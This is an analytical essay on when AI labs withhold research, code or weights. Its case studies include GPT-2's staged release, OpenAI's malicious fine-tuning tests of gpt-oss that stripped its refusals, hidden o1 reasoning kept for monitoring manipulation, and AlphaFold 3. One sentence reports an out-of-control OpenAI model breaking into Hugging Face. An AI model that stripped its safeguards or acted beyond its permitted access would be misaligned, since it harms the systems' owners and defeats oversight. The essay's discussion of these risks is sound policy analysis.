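MIRI announced in November 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained that most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. He worried that a better understanding of how intelligent systems work could help people build more powerful AI as easily as safer AI. He also wanted his researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they would be safe to share.

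MIRI had no product to protect, so its policy is good evidence that people can sincerely worry about speeding up AI. The policy also had an obvious drawback. In December 2020 MIRI said that the research it had begun in 2017, much of it secret, had largely failed, and outsiders had little way to judge whether they could have rescued it or learned from it. In 2024 MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of research. Secrecy by default has mattered little since then, because warning the public has to be done openly.

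Ilya Sutskever, who had told Musk in 2016 that it was fine not to share the science, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company's only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence and that this would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure, but they did not mention publishing. When Patel asked Sutskever about a technical idea in November 2025, he replied that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and that this was one of them. The company has not broken a promise, but outsiders have no way to tell from what it has released whether the superintelligence it is working on will be safe.

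### Does openness spread power or speed up a race?

The labs disagree about what other people will do with published research and code. Labs that favour openness expect it to spread power and let more people check their work, while those against it expect it to help careless rivals and criminals.

Zuckerberg made the argument about power directly in an August 2026 essay, objecting to the idea that AI is too dangerous for anything but "an extreme concentration of power" (quoted in Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*).

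Thinking Machines' argument is probably better, because it works even if the people in charge mean well. Each lab uses its previous flagship model to produce training data for the next one and to judge the results. The new model therefore inherits the old one's character, and every user gets that same character. Thinking Machines says the place where this happens "becomes a locus of power to be captured", however well the lab does it.

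Openness can also help people defend themselves. An OpenAI model that had gone out of control broke into Hugging Face, the site from which people download most open models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence, Scott reported, because closed systems restrict their use for security work. Anthropic instead gives vetted organisations early access to its models to find and fix flaws, as The Next Web described, but defenders it hasn't vetted may lack that access when they are attacked.

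In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg extended this into a general claim that if everyone has similar models, large institutions with more computers should be able to hold off small groups with bad intentions. He added computing power to Altman's 2015 argument that the good majority will restrain the rest.

In July 2026, during the American dispute over open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed in a company statement that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he objected that attack and defence are not always evenly matched. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. More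 computers would not close that gap, because much of the delay is in testing, manufacturing and delivery. Developers also cannot monitor how released weights are used or take them back.

This seems right about biology, if models really can give that much help. It is much less clear for computer security, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw in hours. So whether to release a model probably depends on the kind of danger, and a lab could reasonably release a model good at programming and withhold one good at virology.

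A lab can release a withheld model a year later but can't take back weights it has released, which is a strong reason for caution when it is unsure. Zuckerberg and Thinking Machines could answer that concentrated power may be just as hard to undo, and that a year's delay matters if one company uses it to get permanently ahead. Neither side has shown that the irreversible outcome it fears is the more likely one.

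The argument about a race, which Slate Star Codex and Bostrom made against OpenAI's founders, applies most directly to methods. Liang's remark that secrecy gives only a temporary lead weakens the arguments both for and against keeping methods secret. If rivals would find a method within a few months anyway, publishing it does little harm, and keeping it secret does little to concentrate power. Anthropic's policy makes most sense for findings that others would take years to make, but the public would also gain most from seeing those findings.

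Releasing model weights can also speed up a race. Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch, but in the last phase it used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Axios reported. Within months, a model that one company had released was helping another train its own. Whether this spreads power or speeds up a race depends on how much one trusts Thinking Machines.

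Each company's default suits its business. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Thinking Machines earns money when customers adapt open ones, and Meta earns its money from advertising. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed labs stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open weights. These incentives are a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but they don't refute any of them. MIRI, which had nothing to sell, held much the same view of capabilities research as Anthropic.

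Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree less in practice than their statements suggest, because both want someone to test a powerful model before anyone releases its weights. Zuckerberg wants Meta's directors to approve the standard, while Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could show whether a model helps people make weapons, but not how much a published training method would help a less careful rival. Anthropic and Thinking Machines would therefore still disagree about what to do with the efficiency method, even if the tests were perfect.

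## When safety is a reason to withhold research

Anthropic would keep an efficiency method secret because it thinks faster progress is dangerous in general. A lab can give a more definite reason when a finding would help someone do a particular harm, such as running a fraud or making a pathogen. To justify withholding the finding, the lab has to make four claims:

1. Publication would help someone do a specific harm.
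2. That person could not soon get the same help elsewhere.
3. The help to attackers outweighs the help to defenders and to science.
4. No milder measure would do.

If any one of these is false, the lab should publish, or at least publish more than it had planned to.

### The argument and the objections

OpenAI researchers helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in February 2018, two months before the Charter. It described how criminals and governments might use AI to fake speech, automate hacking and carry out drone attacks. It suggested that researchers assess some work for risk before publishing it, and recommended borrowing practices from computer security.

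It is hard to specify the harm that a piece of AI research could cause. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) notes that much AI research develops general abilities with many uses. A program that writes fluent English can produce poems or phishing emails, so a lab could say "someone might misuse this" about almost anything it makes. To specify the harm, the lab has to explain who would do what, and how the research would help them.

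A finding with an obvious harmful use is dangerous only if people who would misuse it can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether attackers would read the research, understand it and have whatever else they need to apply it. The answer depends on what the lab releases. A new idea mainly helps skilled groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. So a lab's concern that fraudsters would misuse its weights is not by itself a reason to withhold the paper.

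The second claim depends on who the attackers are. Shevlane and Dafoe reason that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Some governments employ researchers who could make such findings without the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that labs should consider all the likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable, and a gang of fraudsters does not employ researchers with that level of skill.

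Researchers who want to publish often argue that a rival will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think they should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule makes sense for a conference, which decides for many labs at once, but is less convincing for a single lab that can't stop the others. If five rivals are about to publish, a sixth lab won't protect anyone for long by withholding its work. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that a delay can still help if defenders use it to prepare.

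Defenders learn from published research too, and in computer security they often gain more than attackers do. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker first and the public later, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. The maker can often write a fix within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Keeping the flaw secret for years would not have been safe, because attackers might well have found it on their own.

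Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research often lacks these advantages. In one fraud, criminals used generated speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. A system for detecting fake voices might have to listen to private calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also run their fakes through a published detector and use only those it misses.

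Publishing research in other fields can also help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium would help a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour defend against one. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse overall "in a significant fraction of cases".

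That conclusion covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out economic growth, scientific progress and public control over technology, any of which might outweigh a modest increase in fraud. They also note, citing Bostrom's 2017 paper, that openness lets outsiders see some of what labs are working on. Secrecy therefore carries a safety risk, because outsiders can't object to a reckless project they don't know about.

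In the race that Bostrom feared, careless developers could cause harm without any attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their method could cover careless users as well as malicious ones. But if the danger comes from a defect in the technology, that is a reason to publish, because other researchers may be able to fix the defect once they have read about it.

Labs also usually have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the choice into what a lab releases, when, and to whom. A lab could publish a method without the code, wait six months before publishing, or send the details only to people who build defences. Labs already make such choices, often for practical or commercial reasons.

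The best argument against partial measures is that the withheld material leaks. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a controlled service before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### GPT-2

OpenAI publicly used its safety exception for the first time on February 14, 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published its results in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and phishing messages in bulk.

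OpenAI quoted its Charter's forecast that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case. It called the decision "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it claimed only that it could limit who had such a model at first and gain some time for discussion.

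At first OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it switched to "staged release", MIT Technology Review reported. It would release successively larger versions and watch for harm between steps, while selected research institutions studied the full model.

| Parameters | Released | What OpenAI reported at that point |
|---|---|---|
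| 124 million | February 2019 | Fears of fake news, impersonation and spam |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| 774 million | August 2019 | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | No strong evidence of misuse |

The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the final release to November 5.

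Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure does not apply to GPT-2's unedited output.

The Cornell researchers also asked readers to give text from three of the models a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase at the last step made it more inclined to release the full model. The online appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes groups of 125 people surveyed on different dates, so a gap of 0.19 could easily be due to chance. The reasoning is also risky if a lab repeats it, because each model can seem only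 slightly more capable than the one before, even when the last is much more capable than the first.

OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, short of the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy it had estimated in August that a working system would need. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, a website with a million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. OpenAI published its detector anyway, while admitting that this would help people evade it.

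Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Its researchers made versions for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. However, OpenAI had found no sign that anyone was using the model to produce such propaganda.

Outsiders soon weakened the case for waiting. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version before OpenAI released its own, to show that a malicious group could do the same. The chip maker Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But some other developers followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face held back a large model based on GPT-2, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. By August nobody had publicly released a full-size model, which OpenAI took as a sign that labs could coordinate.

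The Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang made a detailed case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He distinguished technologies that destroy, such as bombs and engineered viruses, from those that deceive. He argued that secrecy may be the only defence against a bomb, but that people who know about a deception are much harder to fool. Stalin's censors could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew this was possible. Photoshop has done little damage because everyone has heard of it. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date.

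Zhang was probably right about photographs, but text is harder. Shevlane and Dafoe object that constant suspicion is a burden and may make people distrust true information too. Zhang had also argued that GPT-2 wrote too incoherently to be dangerous, but he later added a correction because he had linked to the wrong samples, and the right ones were much closer to OpenAI's chosen examples.

Other critics thought the danger was a pretext. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the researcher Zachary Lipton's suggestion that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he released his own team's model, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI, arguing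 that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that social media had never been so important as a source of truth.

Altman called the worry misplaced in his April 2026 principles, but he also credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successively more capable systems so that society can adjust to each one. He called this one of the most important things the company had figured out.

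Anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 model since November 2019, apparently without serious harm. This is good evidence that the model was not very dangerous, but much weaker evidence that the delay was a mistake. Suppose OpenAI had seen a 5% chance of a harm 100 times as bad as the delay, and thought the delay could prevent it. The expected harm from releasing immediately would have been five times the harm of waiting, despite a 95% chance that nothing would go wrong. Even ten releases, each with a 5% risk, would all pass without harm about 60% of the time.

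The better criticism of OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model is that it could not have prevented much harm. OpenAI eventually released the model, its detector for generated text was too weak to rely on, and other groups had already built equivalents. The delay did let OpenAI watch how people used the smaller versions before it released larger ones, which was somewhat useful when nobody knew what to expect. But other researchers had to work without the full model for about nine months.

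OpenAI may also have been right about the kind of harm but wrong about which model would cause it. In 2019 it warned that attackers could use language models to write phishing messages, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of attackers doing so. But a lab can keep saying that the next model will be the dangerous one, and a release that causes no harm will never prove it wrong. A lab therefore needs a way to measure the danger before it decides whether to withhold a model.

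### Who should decide, and when

OpenAI consulted widely about GPT-2 but made every decision itself. Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that labs could use misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves", and thought established procedures would make this harder. They pointed to biology, where specialist bodies classify microorganisms by risk, and to medical research, where ethics boards review a study before it begins.

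Google already had a procedure of sorts in 2019. It said that it generally shared its research, but only after reviewing how people might abuse it. Its reviewers considered the scale of the benefit and the harm, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the risk. Those questions are close to the four claims, but Google chose the questions and answered them itself.

After GPT-2, OpenAI joined a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. In 2021, the Partnership recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers, that managers review those harms early in a project, and that conferences set up a separate review for risky work. An early review can change what researchers work on before they have a finished paper they want to publish. Its weakness is that nobody yet knows what the project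 will find.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model. That way, outside testers would not have to fear losing their access if they published something unflattering about the lab.

Many researchers supported review in principle. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey between September 16 and October 13, 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Asked whether institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed.

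The 59% agreed to a fairly modest kind of review, which Zhang and colleagues defined as a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could lead to a real decision, such as not publishing part of the work. The review did not have to include anyone from outside the lab. The survey therefore doesn't show support for an independent board or for letting a conference reject a paper as dangerous. The NeurIPS conference went further the next year and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers.

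Zhang and colleagues also had each respondent rate three of seven things a researcher might share. Of those asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84% said it must be shared every time, but only 22% of those asked about the trained model said the same. By that standard, OpenAI's first decision on GPT-2, to publish a paper and withhold the weights, was ordinary. Far more of these researchers would have objected to a lab that published no account of its method.

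The respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their published work was less influential on average. They all answered before chatbots became a large business, so their views may have changed since.

### gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman had said in July that the models needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that attackers can retrain a released model to ignore its safety rules.

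Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave an open-weight model extra training to make it as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Developers of such models had usually tested how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this measured the wrong thing, because a determined attacker would modify the model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

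OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and its general abilities hardly changed. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialised data, and another on 264 computer-security puzzles. OpenAI did not release either version.

They compared the results with o3's, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

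| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or none |
| Compared with o3 | Worse on most of OpenAI's own tests, about equal on an outside group's | Worse on every test |
| Main weakness | Finding errors in laboratory procedures, where it stayed below the experts | Attacking a simulated network, where it failed every time without hints |

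The hacking version failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. More training on security puzzles did not fix these problems.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology version with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The biology version was generally the most capable, but on most tests at least one existing model came close. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open models. OpenAI's safety advisers agreed that gpt-oss did not reach the High level, and the company released the weights.

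This was a much better way to decide than the one OpenAI used in 2019, when it guessed at GPT-2's harms first and gathered evidence over the next nine months. With gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the first claim directly and the second by comparison with other models, before a release it could not undo. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Meta and DeepSeek did not visibly ask what malicious fine-tuning would do to their models.

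The study has several limits. A real attacker might do better with more data, better tools or help from other models. The attacker might also retrain the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which Wallace and colleagues did not try. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work. The researchers also gave the rival models no malicious training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were. If so, gpt-oss adds even less danger than the study found.

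Comparing a new model with existing ones raises the same difficulty as GPT-2's credibility scores. If each lab asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one released, a long series of small increases can lead to a very dangerous model without anyone having made a bad decision. Wallace and colleagues recognized this and wrote that labs should also consider the total risk. OpenAI's High level is meant to set a fixed limit on that risk, but such a limit is useful to outsiders only if they know where it is.

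OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods. One of them, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine (METR, 2025). METR had called six of the 17 urgent. It judged that OpenAI carried out five of those and partly addressed the sixth, which was to state clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

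OpenAI also controlled what METR could look at and publish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and submitted its account to OpenAI for approval. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. It could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea, which a neutral board could have asked.

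### Milder measures

Staged release has a limit for model weights, because the last stage is as irreversible as releasing everything at once. With structured access, the lab avoids this by running the model as a controlled service, so it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

In April 2026, Anthropic used a strict form of structured access for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it thought the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Only selected organisations got access, and they used the model to secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better at discovering them.

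Anthropic kept this level of ability from the public for about two months. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Delaying release in this way resembles coordinated disclosure, and it suits hacking much better than biology, where two months would be far too short to prepare a defence.

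However, structured access is a poor substitute for publication. Customers can find out what a model does but not how the lab made it, and outside scientists can't examine the weights.

A lab that wants to release weights can try to make the model less dangerous by removing harmful material from its training data. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in October 2026, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

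OpenAI had a similar experience with biology. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way, and found that the two performed about equally well in biology. Removing data may work better for narrow facts than for broad skills. No lab wants to remove what makes a model good at programming, and much of that also makes it good at hacking.

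These measures don't apply directly to a paper, which has no user accounts to close or training data to filter, but a lab can leave out the dangerous details. Wallace and colleagues' study might have taught attackers how to retrain a model, so they described the method in general terms and withheld the retrained weights. They judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk. Outsiders learned what OpenAI had tested and found, and could criticise both.

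## Withholding for competitive reasons

OpenAI left some details out of its gpt-oss study to avoid helping attackers. A lab can also withhold research, code or weights for competitive reasons, either to keep rivals from using them or to make customers pay for them. OpenAI's Charter makes no exception for this, but OpenAI has named competition as one of its reasons for secrecy at least twice. Staff at Google DeepMind have described the same motive there.

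### Signs of the motive

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers makes it harder for criminals to remove the safety training, and it can charge customers for access. Either motive would lead to the same decision, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the decision. The people who made the decision may not agree on the motive either.

One way to define the motive is to ask what the lab would have done without rivals or sales to protect. If it would have published, it withheld for competitive reasons, whatever else it said. If it would have kept the work secret anyway, the commercial advantage was a bonus. Only the lab can answer that question, and perhaps not even the lab, but outsiders can look for four signs that safety was the reason:

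- The lab names a specific harm.
- It gives the details to vetted outsiders.
- It sets a date for reviewing the decision.
- It publishes the details that could not hurt anyone.

Whether a lab publishes harmless details is probably the most informative sign of why it withholds others, because danger can't explain hiding harmless ones. A review date is less informative, because commercial secrets also lose value over time, and a company then loses little by releasing them. How much outside access reveals depends on how the lab chooses who gets it, since giving access to whoever pays is just selling it. A lab could also fake some of these signs, for instance by naming a frightening harm that it doesn't expect.

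| What the lab withheld | Specific harm named | Details for vetted outsiders | Date for review | Harmless details published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's weights (2020) | Yes, such as spam and harassment | A few researchers could use the model, without its weights | None, though OpenAI planned to widen access | Yes, in a paper |
| How OpenAI trained GPT-4 (2023) | No | Planned, for unnamed third parties | None | Very few |
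| o1's raw reasoning (2024) | Only vaguely | None mentioned | None | Only as summaries |
| AlphaFold 3's code and weights (2024) | No | Not at first, even for a reviewer | Only after a protest | Yes, including the training data's sources |
| Google DeepMind's "strategic" papers (2025) | None reported | None reported | Six months | Unclear |

### GPT-3

OpenAI posted its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. The paper described the model's design and training data, but OpenAI did not release the model itself. In June, as TechTalks reported, the company began to offer developers paid access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back.

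OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of open-sourcing its models. The income would help pay for its "ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". The models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could respond to misuse, which it could not do once other people had the model.

The argument about misuse had some substance. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before launch, considering its risks and how freely it let users generate text. OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns. It later wrote in a comment to a US government agency that offering its main models this way had let it reduce risks it discovered only after release.

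The argument about size is weaker. It explains why a small business would want an API, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights from the universities and larger companies that could have run them, since OpenAI could have offered both.

OpenAI openly gave revenue as a reason for withholding GPT-3's weights. It did not need a safety exception to do so, because its publication clause covers research, which it had published. Publishing the research without the weights also matched what most machine-learning researchers expected at the time. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, far more of them insisted on a description of the methods than on release of the trained model.

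OpenAI limited outsiders' access to GPT-3. It started its academic programme with what it called a very limited number of researchers, although tens of thousands had applied. In September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. Microsoft had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, which made it a valuable partner but is not evidence that it was a safer recipient than a university.

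### GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI stopped explaining its method as well. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

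OpenAI did not say what harm could come from publishing the details it withheld about GPT-4, such as the number of parameters. Its system card covered risks including disinformation and cyberattacks, but knowing the number of parameters would not help someone spread disinformation. Most of the risks it covered come from using the model, and OpenAI was already selling access to it.

The system card also covered proliferation, the spread of such models to more developers. This gives OpenAI a better argument for withholding details of the training, because they could help someone build another GPT-4 without any of OpenAI's safeguards. But in 2023, anyone with the money and skill to do that was very likely competing with OpenAI for customers, so withholding the details to limit proliferation largely meant withholding them from competitors.

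One omission is easier to interpret. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, before the training finished. It trained smaller models with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the loss, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the small models. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately. OpenAI published the chart but set GPT-4's computing power to 1 and expressed the other models' as fractions of it. Readers could see that the method worked, but not how much computing power GPT-4's training had used. That figure would be useful to a rival planning its budget, but probably not to a criminal.

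OpenAI did publish some useful work, including Evals, its software for testing models. It also presented its method for predicting a model's abilities as a contribution to safety, because forecasts help a lab prepare. The report gives much more detail about how well GPT-4 works than about how OpenAI made it.

OpenAI also planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of being more open. It did not name them, set a date or promise to publish their advice, so it could have carried out the plan without the public finding out. The plan treated both competition and safety as reasons to withhold details, whereas OpenAI's Charter had given only safety and security as reasons to publish less.

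That month, Fortune quoted Sutskever's remark in The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much. He was talking about AGI, which did not exist. For the present, he had called safety a less salient reason for withholding than competition. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* also interpreted him as saying that staying ahead of competitors came first.

He took a similar position in a talk that Stanford University posted in April. According to the summary in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he accepted that open-source AI prevents its builders from concentrating power, but thought it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models. He also said that OpenAI was already closed, although current capabilities were not that high.

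This is unusually good evidence of motive, because it comes from OpenAI's chief scientist and did not help the company's image. It suggests that OpenAI would have said more about GPT-4 if it had no competitors. But he was only one of the people who ran OpenAI, and others may have worried more about safety.

There is also a safety argument for withholding methods before models become dangerous. A dangerous model may be built mostly with the same method as its fairly harmless predecessor, and a lab can't withdraw a paper once rivals have read it. If that was OpenAI's reason, it could have withheld the parts likely to carry over to later models and published the rest.

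### o1's hidden reasoning

OpenAI previewed o1 on September 12, 2024. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. API customers pay for this text but can't read it. ChatGPT users see a summary of it.

Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quoted OpenAI's explanation for hiding the model's reasoning from users. OpenAI hoped to monitor the reasoning one day for signs that a model was manipulating its user. It said this would work only if the model could write freely, so it could not train the model to keep its reasoning polite or within policy, and it did not want to show users the resulting reasoning. It said it had also considered user experience and "competitive advantage".

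The argument about monitoring is a reason not to train the model on how its reasoning looks, but it doesn't by itself justify hiding the reasoning. OpenAI could leave the reasoning alone and still let people read it. The likely link is public pressure. If users kept posting offensive or alarming passages, OpenAI would be tempted to train the model to produce nicer ones, and monitors would then learn less from the text. That is plausible, but a company could also face that pressure without changing its training.

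Competition explains the decision more directly. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning. To prevent that, OpenAI had to hide all of the raw reasoning, including the harmless parts, and it did, even for users who only want help with a crossword. OpenAI could have addressed its concern about ordinary users by showing the reasoning only to researchers, but the explanation Willison quoted does not mention that option.

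Willison, who builds software with these models, objected that he could no longer see how a model had handled his instructions. In *What Is Reasoning*, Ronacher (2026) wrote in August that closed models now usually hide their reasoning, while open-weight models reveal it. He also mentioned a new paper on how to extract the hidden text.

The publication clause doesn't clearly apply here, because the text a model writes for a customer is not OpenAI's research. OpenAI's decision matters more as evidence that, eighteen months after GPT-4, the company was again treating competition as an ordinary reason for secrecy, to be weighed together with safety.

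### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps scientists understand diseases and design drugs. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, and other scientists used it to build tools. DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The new version also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and potential drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* appeared in the journal Nature on May 8, 2024, without the code.

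DeepMind instead offered a free website for non-commercial use, limited at first to ten predictions a day. Users had to choose small molecules from a fixed list and could not enter a new drug. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a protest letter to Nature, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that this made it impossible to test one of the paper's central claims. They thought the paper disclosed enough for an announcement on a company website but not for a scientific journal.

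Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for Nature. He asked repeatedly for the code but never received it, and he told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. According to GEN, a biotechnology news service, he did not get to review the revised paper. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal considers many factors in such decisions, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", but she did not say that biosecurity had decided this case. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the small added risk. This suggests that biosecurity should not have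 been the deciding factor. However, the conclusion may have covered only the restricted website, so it does not prove that DeepMind thought the code was safe to release.

DeepMind initially said that the AlphaFold 3 website struck the right balance between access for researchers and "protecting commercial interests", according to an extract from Nature's news coverage published on Human Progress. Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, and leaving new drug molecules off the website protected exactly that business.

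After more than 500 people signed the letter, the paper's authors promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. In November 2024, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) announced that DeepMind had released the code for running it. Anyone could download the code, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to ask. The code's licence, which Elofsson gives in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, forbids commercial use. Such a licence deters a drug company, which can be sued, much more than it deters a terrorist. Checking who asks for the weights could help keep out either.

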